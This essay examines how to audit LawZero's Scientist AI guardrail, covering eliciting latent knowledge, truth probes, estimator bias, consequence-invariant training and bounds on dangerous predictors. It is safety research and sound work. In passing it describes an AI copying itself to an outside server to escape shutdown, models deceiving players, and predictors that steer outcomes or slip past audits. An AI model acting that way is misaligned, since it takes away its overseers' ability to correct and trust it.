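0.183 × log 2.75 + 0.817 × log 0.875 ≈ 0.076

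per case. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of log 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 39 cases on average. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

| True probability of harm | Rival estimate | Cases needed on average for odds of 20 to 1 | Harmful cases expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.183 | 0.067 | 39 | 7 |
| 0.067 | 0.183 | 52 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,100 | 2 |
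| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 2.1 million | 2 |

These averages understate how many cases the auditor should plan for. After 39 cases, there is still a 13% chance that the evidence favours the wrong estimate. The auditor needs about 160 cases to have a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but updates to the same network in the same week may fail for the same reason. If the outcomes of 39 updates have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 8 independent updates.

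The better of two estimates can still be wrong, as with the coin. If 30% of updates cause outages, it takes about 14 cases on average to favour 0.183 over 0.067 by 20 to 1, but about 75 to favour 0.30 over 0.183 by the same margin. An auditor should therefore compare the forecasts with the observed frequency as well as with each other.

#### Outcomes that the system influences

If a guardrail blocks an update, nobody learns whether the update would have caused an outage. The record contains only actions that the guardrail rated safe enough, so it can reveal underestimated risks but not overestimated ones. An operator can fill part of this gap by running blocked updates on an isolated copy of the network.

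A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose the probability of an outage is 0.30 if staff do nothing and 0.05 if they take precautions, which they do whenever the published forecast is above 0.10. No published forecast can then be right, because any number above 0.10 makes the true probability 0.05 and any other number makes it 0.30. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in the 2026 design by treating a published prediction as an intervention in the world. They look for a number that remains the system's prediction after it accounts for the effects of publishing that number, and acknowledge that there may be none. The auditor can avoid the problem by asking for separate forecasts with and without precautions, and scoring the one that matches what staff did.

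#### What a bad record leaves open

Comparing forecasts with outcomes tests the whole system at once. If the system forecasts an outage probability of 0.067 and outages follow 30% of updates, the comparison reveals the total error, but not that half of it comes from the estimator and half from the gap between Pn and P*. Problems with the sampler, the prior or the data, or a misread question, could produce the same error.

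The earlier tests help narrow down the cause. If the sampler passes the consistency check on the same questions, and independent rescoring of theories from several sources finds no serious errors in the likelihoods, the auditor can look for the cause in the prior, the data or the available hypotheses. Without those tests, a developer might retrain an estimator that was already correct.

A good record doesn't show that every part is accurate either, because errors can cancel. If T3 were correct, they would cancel, and it would take more than 1,200 cases on average to distinguish the system's 0.067 from the true value of 0.05 at odds of 20 to 1.

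### Rare and irreversible harms

A hospital that installs 100 updates a year would need about 21 years to collect 2,100 cases. Its network, software and attackers would all change in that time, so the early cases might be little help in predicting the later ones. Pooling records from many hospitals is faster, but it only helps if their risks are similar.

Some harms don't provide a series of cases for testing predictions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that weakens people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. If people lose control permanently, they learn the outcome too late to correct the forecast. Other statements, such as those about an agent's intentions, may never be confirmed or refuted, so an auditor has to find other ways to test how the system interprets them.

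For a rare harm, an auditor can sometimes test a system's predictions about the steps that lead to it. Suppose a serious outage requires a faulty update, a failed backup and a failure by staff to intervene, and each has a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. The probability of all three is then one in 1,000. A system that estimates one in 10,000 might underestimate each step by the same factor, giving it a probability of 0.046 instead of 0.1. Detecting that error takes about 120 cases per step on average, or about 360 in total, compared with 2,100 if the auditor tests only the prediction for the outage itself. The hospital can stage most of the 360 cases in drills, by switching off a backup or planting a fault on a test network.

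This works only if behaviour in the drills resembles behaviour in a real emergency. It also covers only the causes of harm that somebody has thought of. If a serious outage can also start with a power failure, the system could forecast all three steps correctly and still underestimate the total risk.

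## Testing whether a statement means what its reader takes it to mean

Suppose a hospital guardrail uses a system to estimate the probability that a software update exposes patient records, and 20% of updates do. Nobody sees the leaks happen, but reviewers inspect every update and catch 40% of the leaks, so they report exposure for 8% of updates. If the system interprets "this update exposes patient records" as "a careful reviewer would report that it does", its estimate of 0.08 is correct for that second statement. But the guardrail's threshold is 0.10, so it allows an update that has a 0.20 probability of exposing records.

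The system could pass every test described so far. Its sampler and estimator agree because they share the reading. Its forecasts match the recorded outcomes because the only recorded outcomes are the reviewers' reports. Its probabilities for "exposes" and "does not expose" add up to one.

### Two reporters that agree on all the training data

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse the general problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate as good. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation,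 even though the footage doesn't show it.

A developer could add a reporter, a further output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the developer trains the reporter on those situations and hopes it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

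The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers from that. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions. It predicts what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
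|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that looks real on camera | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters have the same loss because the training data contain no situation that fools people. If people mislabel a few of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss, since it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they count any plausible failure as a counterexample, even if it is unlikely. They show that good answers to ordinary questions could come from either reporter, but not which reporter training would usually produce.

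The system in the hospital example behaves like a human simulator. Its reading of the question, which I will call the reviewer reading, gives the right answer whenever careful reviewers would be right.

### LawZero's answer

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this through the training data. They attribute claims to their sources, which they call contextualisation, and they call a record that somebody said something a communication act. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but Ptolemy did write it. Text with no truth value is also turned into a record, so "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said "Hello!" The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

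Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if pages claiming that the Earth is flat flooded the internet. In ordinary training, each copy would push a language model towards the claim. After contextualisation, each copy is mainly evidence about the people who make the claim. The copies should also make the claim more probable, but how much depends on their sources. If independent sources are each twice as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, ten of them multiply the odds that it is true by 1,024, while ten copies of one source only double the odds. The system therefore has to learn from the names and dates which sources copy one another.

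In many subjects, contextualisation leaves few factual statements. The design therefore requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a query involves a record that somebody claimed X. The Predictor then has to assign "X is true" a probability, and so learns indirectly whether people's claims are true.

This rule guarantees a variable with the right name, but the name alone doesn't determine what the variable means. Bengio and colleagues expect wide reuse of the same words to fix the meaning, an effect they call semantic anchoring. For example, the words "exposes patient records" occur in measurements, paraphrases, translations, denials and claims by many people. A hidden meaning would need extra description and would fit some of these uses badly.

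The design therefore combines rules that a developer can enforce with assumptions about what the network will learn.

| Part of the design | Status in the 2026 paper | How an auditor can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor trains only on contextualised data | Requirement | Inspect the records |
| "X is true" is among the explanations for a claim that X | Requirement | Inspect the Explainer's proposals |
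| With enough data, the best causal models typically give facts a central role in explaining what people say | Assumption 4.10 | Inspect the Explainer's proposals, and compare answers about a fact with answers about claims of it |
| With enough data and computing, the Predictor doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data warrant it | Assumption 4.11 | Test the system with different wordings |

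#### Where people share a mistake

Assumption 4.10 is most plausible when people make unrelated mistakes. If a hundred reviewers each overlook something different, the leak is the best common explanation for what most of them write. But if one misleading screen fools all of them, the screen explains their reports better than the leak does. Bengio and colleagues correctly observe that facts cause beliefs, which then cause statements, but this also means that beliefs are a more direct cause of statements than facts are.

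Only cases where the two readings make different predictions can help distinguish them. Suppose reviewers would miss a leak but a forensic test would find it. If the test is right 99% of the time, a factual record that the update exposed patient data has a probability of 0.99 under the intended reading and 0.01 under the reviewer reading. If the reviewer reading takes ten fewer bits to state, it starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Two such factual records change the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of the intended reading. A million factual records of leaks that reviewers would also find would not change the odds, because both readings predict them equally well.

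The reviewer reading could well be the shorter one, because a system trained mostly on communication acts has to learn how people form beliefs anyway, and reusing that knowledge adds little length. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a related difficulty for a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more variable. A human simulator can make its answers more variable by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the events that fit the observations. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this modified version is too.

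If the data don't settle the meaning, Assumption 4.11 implies that the Predictor should remain uncertain. That would help a guardrail. In the hospital example, a system that gives weight w to the intended reading reports a probability of

w × 0.20 + (1 − w) × 0.08

which exceeds the threshold of 0.10 whenever w is above one sixth. The danger is a system that has confidently settled on the reviewer reading.

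#### What LawZero concedes

Bengio and colleagues write that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer writes its reasoning in sentences, and an auditor can ask about each one, but the network may also contain information that none of the sentences express.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. The system might withhold something it has worked out, but with enough data and computing its confident answers would be trustworthy, and a guardrail can treat uncertainty as a reason to block. This argument depends on the system and its user giving the question the same meaning. For example, a confident "no" from the hospital's system could correctly answer whether a reviewer would report a leak, when the user meant to ask whether there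 was one.

Bengio named this risk when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He has arguments that the meanings of the variables should not drift, but said he couldn't completely rule out drift. He suggested evaluations that check whether the meanings match those of an ordinary language model. This comparison could reveal a strange meaning, but it is less likely to reveal the reviewer reading, because an ordinary language model also learns from what people write and may share that reading.

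### What the proposed tests can find

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of wording. An auditor can use minimal pairs, which are questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's claim. The auditor can also rephrase or translate a statement, ask about its consequences and contradictions, and try subjects on which the training data contained mostly claims.

These tests are good at detecting a crude misreading, in which the system takes "X" to mean "somebody has said X". Many people have said that the Earth is flat and many have said that it is not, so such a system would give both statements a probability near 1 and fail the contradiction test. It is much harder to detect a system that takes "X" to mean "a careful reviewer would accept X", because a careful reviewer's judgments are also consistent.

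| Test | Finds "somebody has said X"? | Finds "a careful reviewer would report X"? |
|---|---|---|
| "X" against "the vendor said X" | Yes | Rarely, because reviewers and vendors often disagree |
| Paraphrase and translation | Sometimes, if people use one wording more than another | No, if the reviewer would understand both wordings |
| Entailment and contradiction | Often | No, if the reviewer would reason correctly |
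| Subjects with few factual statements in training | Yes, if popular claims there are false | Only if careful people are wrong there and the auditor has the right answer |
| Cases that fool careful people | Yes, if the auditor has the right answer | Yes, if the system has the information that people lack |

If the system passes the proposed tests, the auditor can conclude that it distinguishes a claim from a report of that claim, and that it uses one stable meaning across the wordings tested. To learn whether that meaning is the intended one, the auditor needs cases where careful people get the answer wrong but the right answer is available.

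The hospital could create such cases by planting leaks in updates to an isolated copy of its network and keeping the updates whose leaks its reviewers miss. Suppose the system gives these updates the same low probability of exposure as updates without a leak. It may be using the reviewer reading, or it may have missed the leaks too. To tell which, the auditor can ask for a forecast that depends on the leak, such as how much data will leave the network overnight. If this forecast is accurate while the probability of exposure stays low, that is strong evidence of a misreading, because the system is using information about the leak in one answer but not in the other.

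If the system instead recognises all 60 leaks that the reviewers missed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the system would overlook fewer than about 5% of leaks of the same kind. This result provides little evidence about concealment too sophisticated for the auditor to devise, the case that Christiano and colleagues most want to cover.

### Experiments on truth and reported belief

The available experiments use ordinary language models, so they bear on the Scientist AI only indirectly. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the preprint behind the KaBLE benchmark, reported that GPT-4o and other models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested how much this depends on wording. They took 500 true and 500 false statements from KaBLE and asked 10 open models questions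 of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

With "I vaguely remember", the models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate on true statements. Nguyen and Salim also added instructions that required or forbade checking the facts. The table gives the accuracy on false statements.

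| Expression | No added instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models could often answer the question about belief, but tended to answer one about the facts instead. Part of the improvement may have come simply from the instruction making the models more likely to say yes, which would also raise these scores. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a further experiment that reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to a false claim. The model's accuracy about the user's belief rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy about whether the claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. Most of the other nine models showed little or no benefit.

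The models answered a question about fact when asked one about belief, which is the reverse of the confusion in the reviewer reading. This still matters to an auditor because a small change in wording changed which question the models answered. A test with only a few minimal pairs, all using the same verb, could easily miss the problem.

#### Markers for facts

Contextualisation relies on a model learning that a particular wording marks facts, and applying this to new subjects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested something similar by training models to accept false statements that carry a tag. It then tested them on 50 false statements from two public datasets not used in training. After training on 100 facts, models accepted about 16% of these statements without attributing them to the prompt, and about 54% of new statements from the same source as the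 training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, they accepted about 60% and 76%.

The tag's effect therefore carried over to other sources, and this improved with more training. That is encouraging for LawZero's plan to extend factual wording to subjects where it was rare. But the statements were false, so the models had learned to treat any tagged statement as true. If contextualisation mistakenly records a false claim as a fact, a Predictor might likewise treat it as true.

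#### Looking inside the network

An auditor might try to avoid the problem of wording by reading the network's internal activations with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a truth probe with a probe that separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated features of the activations, which suggests that the models represent truth separately from what people once believed.

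A probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones doesn't show that a language model represents truth separately from what people believe now. Researchers label statements as true or false according to present knowledge, so a probe for truth and a probe for informed present-day opinion would have the same training labels. One paper that trains truth probes cautions that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

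*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a measurable version of the two-reporters problem in a game where models had reason to answer some players honestly and deceive others. In honest contexts, the correct answer is also the model's answer, so a probe trained only on those contexts could learn to detect either. Such probes followed the correct answer in the middle layers, but in later layers their readings inverted when the model deceived. Where labelled examples exist, the paper recommends training probes on honest and deceptive contexts together. This is the same remedy as before, since it adds cases where the correct answer and the model's answer differ.

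Probes can also fail to detect errors that a model learned in training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that standard truth probes classified false facts, implanted in a model by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, much like genuine knowledge. A probe might therefore confirm that a Predictor treats a statement as true even if the Predictor learned it from a mistaken record.

#### A test of contextualised training

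As of late November 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested contextualised training itself. Bengio and colleagues list validating contextualisation as future work. They plan to train the Predictor from scratch, but suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data could provide early evidence. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the existing model would already have learned from text that mixes facts with claims.

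A developer could learn more by training two small models from scratch on the same sources, one with contextualisation and one without. The developer would remove some direct measurements from both training sets and later ask each model about the facts those measurements established. The developer should report the results separately for cases where careful people had been right and cases where they had been wrong. If the contextualised model did better only where people had been right, it might have improved only at predicting what careful people believe. An improvement where they had been wrong would be the first direct evidence that contextualisation helps a model answer questions about the facts themselves.

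## Finding a bias towards particular outcomes in the estimator

In the hospital example, the estimator gave the dangerous theory an eighth of its correct likelihood. From this one error, an auditor can't tell whether the estimator is poor at reading traffic logs, so that it underrates some dangerous theories and overrates others, or whether it underrates dangerous theories wherever they come up. An outcome-directed bias is a pattern of errors that together make one future outcome more likely, and an auditor can see it only across many queries.

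The pattern of the estimator's errors matters because serious harm often requires several mistakes. Suppose an outage happens only if ten unsafe updates get past the guardrail. If the estimator misses each one independently with probability 0.1, all ten get through on average once in ten billion attempts. But they will all get through if it underrates their danger for the same reason.

Such a bias can arise without anything like an intention. LawZero's researchers expect a bias against theories that take a lot of computing, and predicting accidents with several interacting causes probably requires such theories. If so, a shortage of computing alone would push the guardrail towards allowing harm.

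A biased estimator passes the consistency check because a faithful sampler reproduces its bias. Nothing else in LawZero's design corrects the bias, since only the estimator is required to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues expect goals to be harder to hide when the system has to write out its causal reasoning. The written reasoning gives an auditor specific statements to check, but the estimator supplies every probability in it, so a biased estimator can list the dangerous theory and rate it improbable each time.

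Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion, so a chain of plausible steps can't reach a harmful answer without incurring a penalty. That holds if the penalty measures distance from the exact posterior. Penalising incoherence alone would not be enough, since a mistaken posterior can be perfectly coherent.

### Sorting errors by outcome

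Suppose an auditor recalculates 1,000 likelihoods by an independent method and records the log error of each. Ordinary errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 nat (the unit of natural logarithms), so a typical likelihood is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Ten of the likelihoods bear on one outcome, and the estimator lowers each of these by a further factor of eight (2.08 nats), the same error as before.

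The ten shifts move the overall mean by 10 × 2.08 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02. The standard error of that mean is 1 ÷ √1,000, or 0.03, so the shift is within random variation. The overall standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.02, a change of about one standard error. But if the auditor averages only the ten, the standard error is 0.32, and the shift of 2.08 is 6.6 times as large.

How well this works depends on how closely the auditor's group matches the affected likelihoods. The table shows the results for groups of different sizes that all contain the same ten affected likelihoods.

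| Likelihoods in the group | Shift in the mean (nats) | Standard error | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.08 | 0.32 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

An auditor might therefore find the bias by grouping all theories that predict an outage, but miss it by grouping all theories about the network.

An estimator can favour an outcome by making it look less probable than it is, underrating the theories that predict it and overrating the theories that don't. If five of the ten likelihoods were too low and five were too high by the same amount, the average error would be zero and the bias would be missed. The auditor should therefore count an error as positive if it makes the outcome look less probable and negative if it makes the outcome look more probable, whether the likelihood itself is too high or too low.

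The auditor also has to know which outcome to sort by. Testing many outcomes raises the threshold only slowly. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, a group needs to shift by about 3.9 standard errors with 1,000 candidate groupings and about 5.3 with a million. A shift of 6.6 passes both thresholds. It is harder to come up with the right grouping. If an estimator favours one equipment supplier, the affected theories may concern network faults, procurement rules and staff training, and nobody may think to group them together.

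#### Random and stratified audits

An auditor with no outcome in mind can recalculate the likelihoods for randomly chosen queries. If the bias affects one query in 1,000, the chance that n random audits all miss it is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 audits.

However, an auditor can check an affected query without noticing it. Among 3,000 ordinary errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat, about 56 would be at least 2.08 nats too low by chance, and the affected query would look just like them. Collecting ten affected queries takes about 10,000 random audits on average, and the auditor would still have to sort them correctly. Random audits therefore work well against rare errors when the errors are enormous, but not when they are of ordinary size.

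A stratified audit recalculates a set number of likelihoods for each outcome of concern. Suppose the auditor lists 20 harmful outcomes and recalculates 30 likelihoods for each, or 600 in total. With a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, the audit has a 95% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 nats, a little more than a factor of two, that affects all the likelihoods for one outcome. This takes a fifth of the effort of the random audit.

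A shift in one group's scores could also arise because its theories are harder to score. For example, theories about outages may be longer than others, and the estimator may score long theories too low. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor can write matched pairs of theories that differ only in the outcome, such as a software fault that disables the backup power supply and the same fault disabling a printer. If only the dangerous version gets too low a score, the error depends on the outcome. The developer needs to correct the guardrail in either case, but has to know the cause to do so.

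All these audits require likelihoods that someone can recalculate, so they can't be used when the hypotheses are open-ended. Evidence about how the developer trained the estimator doesn't have this limitation.

### Consequence-invariant training

LawZero's main requirement for training is "consequence invariance". Informally, this means that nothing in the training process may favour a predictor because of the effects its answers have in the world. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning from outcomes, as well as comparing saved versions of the network after deployment and keeping the one with the best results. Bengio added in his 2025 talk that training must not reward anticipated future accuracy either, because a system could improve its future accuracy by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

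The requirement still allows a predictor to learn about consequences. It can predict what would happen if we installed a given update, and a later training run can include records of what happened after deployment as ordinary data.

#### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast of that chance, except that it is kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a forecaster can steer the number by choosing among correct forecasts.

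The forecaster holds the number near 5 by giving an upward move a probability of 3/4 when the number is below 5, 1/4 when it is above, and 1/2 when it is at 5. In the long run, the number spends about 93% of its time within two steps of 5. With a constant forecast of 1/2, it would typically be about 100 steps from its starting point after 10,000 moves. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal that the first one steers the number.

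Training on outcomes after deployment would reward a bias towards particular outcomes. A forecaster that always gives 1/2 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One that gives 3/4 or 1/4 has a better expected score, 0.1875, because its forecasts make the outcome more predictable. A developer who kept whichever version scored best in use would therefore select one that steers the outcome, even if nobody cared which outcome occurred.

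The formal version of consequence invariance uses shuffles. A shuffle σ rearranges the possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if it gives a question and its shuffled version the same probability:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In the random walk, one shuffle swaps up and down, so that each position z becomes −z. Let b(z) be the forecast of an upward move at z, minus 1/2. Invariance under this swap requires

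b(−z) = −b(z)

so b(0) has to be zero. A forecaster steering towards 5 has b(0) = 1/4, because it pushes upwards from zero. It also pushes upwards at both 3 and −3, where the rule demands opposite pushes. The rule therefore excludes it.

Bengio and colleagues point out two limits. A forecaster that steers towards zero satisfies the rule, because zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection also depends on how many shuffles turn the outcome into separate, equivalent outcomes that the query language can express, and they do not analyse this.

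The second limit is that invariance offers little protection against an outcome with few equivalents. A forecaster may pull the number towards 5 when it is positive and towards −5 when it is negative, and still satisfy the rule. If the number starts at zero, it would reach each target half the time. One mirror image therefore only halves the chance of steering to a chosen target, and making that chance small takes many equivalents. It is unclear what the equivalents of "people lose control of an AI system" would be, or whether there are many.

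#### What an auditor can verify

The requirement applies to the training process, because a randomly initialised network makes lopsided errors and almost certainly breaks the requirement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal version is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. An auditor can check the informal version more directly, by reading the training code and the records of how the developer chose between saved versions. This would find an explicit reward for outcomes, but not a bias that arose in some other way. How exactly the two versions relate also remains open, although the paper argues that a loss rewarding particular futures would break both.

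Predictions that change what they predict can require a further rule for choosing among them. In the random walk, for example, every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 remains correct after publication. Bengio and colleagues have ordinary code around the Predictor make the choice, using written criteria that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future, which in the random walk would plausibly be 1/2.

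In training, they would ask the estimator only hypothetical questions, such as how probable an event would be if the system answered 0.6. They call ensuring accurate answers an open problem. A system normally publishes only one forecast at a time, so nobody sees what would have happened if it had published a different one. A developer could publish randomly chosen forecasts in harmless experiments and compare the results, but these would be weaker evidence about high-stakes forecasts, which nobody would randomise.

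### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio argues, by analogy with Go, that training is extremely unlikely to produce a biased predictor by accident. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Similarly, a predictor would have to make many well-chosen errors to steer people towards a harmful outcome that is hard to achieve.

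Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

As before, the exact posterior determines which predictors count as dangerous. They sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of randomly initialised predictors that is dangerous in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

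Within each band, the initial dangerous share is at most R_shell, and the share after training is at most C_bad times that, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this bound.

Suppose, for illustration, that one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band and that training raises this share at most a thousandfold. The probability of a dangerous result is then at most one in a billion. If training could raise the share a trillionfold, the bound would be 1, which excludes nothing.

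#### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to miss 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The authors present this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

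Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, because the network uses the same weights for every query. Suppose one predictor in a million has learned to rate any calmly worded reply as safe. If all the risky replies are calmly worded, this flaw produces all 10,000 mistakes, and R_shell is at least one in a million. The Go analogy has the same weakness, because one flaw can make a guardrail fail 10,000 times, whereas winning a game of Go takes a different good move each turn.

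An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that avoids independence. Picture each predictor's errors as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, where all the arrows in one loss band have the same length. A dangerous predictor needs at least a share v of its squared error to lie in m particular dimensions. If the arrows point in random directions, the fraction of them that meets this condition is at most

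exp[−(d ÷ 2) × D], where D = v × log(v ÷ u) + (1 − v) × log((1 − v) ÷ (1 − u)) and u = m ÷ d

With 10,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to the harm, and v = 5%, the limit is about 10^−321. A typical predictor has only 0.1% of its squared error in those ten dimensions, so 5% is extremely unusual.

But the arrows may not point in random directions. If the training loss barely depends on errors in the ten dimensions, ordinary predictors could have large errors there, and 5% could be typical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse in this way. They require training to give queries about harm a minimum weight, which makes the loss more likely to reflect such errors. But a bias in a small fraction of those queries would still barely change the average. In the earlier example with 1,000 likelihoods, the ten shifted scores raise the mean squared error by only about 4%.

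#### Whether training makes them more common

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training provides no signal towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an accidental correlation. One objection is that training might produce an inner optimiser, a process within the network that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors makes no difference, because an inner optimiser would still have to produce the same rare pattern, and nothing in training would push the network towards it.

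The reply is fairly convincing for a complicated plan, but less so for a simple bias. Training favours networks that reach a low loss with limited computing, and such networks may well underrate theories that take a lot of computation to work out. If those are the theories that predict harm, training would make dangerous predictors more common, even without any signal about consequences.

Bengio and colleagues propose a useful test for this bias. A developer could take networks with equal loss and check whether anything visible to the training process, such as gradient size, predicts which networks are dangerous by a proxy measure. A strong relationship would suggest a large C_bad.

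#### Whether anyone can measure the two terms

The paper states that nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. Experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small, for instance if adversarial testers find many dangerous predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find any doesn't prove the claim.

If a developer trains 300 predictors independently and finds none dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of training runs produce a dangerous one. Showing that fewer than one in a million do would take about three million runs. Both figures assume that the developer can recognise a dangerous predictor, but the definition refers to an exact posterior that nobody can calculate.

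R_shell is even harder to sample because it describes randomly initialised networks with the same loss as trained ones, and almost every random network has a very high loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

They offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, the risk of deploying it approaches the risk of deploying the posterior. This result needs no assumption about rarity, but it gives no protection until training brings the Predictor close to the posterior, and it depends entirely on accuracy.

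### A loss built from learned likelihoods

The argument that R_shell is small assumes that the loss meets the paper's Requirement 3.34, under which the loss is zero only at the exact posterior Pn. A loss built from a learned likelihood is zero at p̂ instead.

If p̂ has a dangerous bias, the bound becomes useless. The predictors in the lowest loss band then closely match p̂, so nearly all of them are dangerous and R_shell is close to 1. The inequality still holds, because its proof works for any loss, but C_bad is at least 1 here, so the product gives no useful limit. Every step that lowers the loss brings the network closer to the bias. An auditor reading the training code would find fixed data and learned scores, but no reward for outcomes.

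In the 2026 design, the Predictor assigns probabilities to the explanatory statements used in its own training. Errors in those probabilities could reinforce one another unless the rest of the loss is enough to correct them.

An estimator can fit the data well and still differ from the exact posterior. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, and every possible bias was equally probable beforehand. The probability of heads that best fits the flips is 0.70, while the exact posterior's probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or about 0.67.

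Some computable losses do have the right minimum when hypotheses are written as programs with explicit probabilities. One method makes the sampler write out every relevant circumstance along with the theory. In the lawn example, it would write that it rained, for how long, how well the lawn drains and whether the sprinkler ran. The probability of a complete description is a product of known numbers, so no network has to estimate a likelihood. A sampler with zero loss then draws complete descriptions from the exact posterior, so the theories in those descriptions follow the exact posterior over theories. But a complete description of a hospital network might contain millions of circumstances, and developers can evaluate the loss on only a tiny sample of such descriptions.

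The other method uses simulation. The developer draws a theory from the prior, runs it to produce data, and trains a network to assign probabilities to theories given the data. Under a proper scoring rule, the network's expected score is best when it outputs the exact posterior. But the simulations almost never produce data much like the real dataset, so the network could be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its score. For either method, someone must first turn a hypothesis written in prose into a program.

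### Slanted priors and data

A bias can also enter through the exact posterior. Suppose a developer writes theories in a language where describing a dangerous update takes ten more bits than describing a safe one. If each bit halves the prior, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 against the dangerous theory. The system would still favour the safe theory even if every likelihood were right and the loss were zero.

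Data, where they exist, can correct this. If the dangerous theory predicts outages after 20% of updates, the safe theory predicts them after 1%, and the true rate is 20%, it takes about 16 updates on average to cancel the ten bits. For a harm that has never happened, there may be no such data, in which case the slant remains. A slanted prior therefore matters most for rare, severe harms, which are the most important ones for a guardrail to catch.

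Selective records have a similar effect. Suppose 20% of updates cause outages, but hospitals report only a quarter of the outages and all of the successes. Outages then make up 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%, of recorded updates, which is below the guardrail's threshold of 10%. LawZero's formal model includes variables that represent which observations get recorded, so the exact posterior can account for selective reporting, but only if other data show how often hospitals omit outages.

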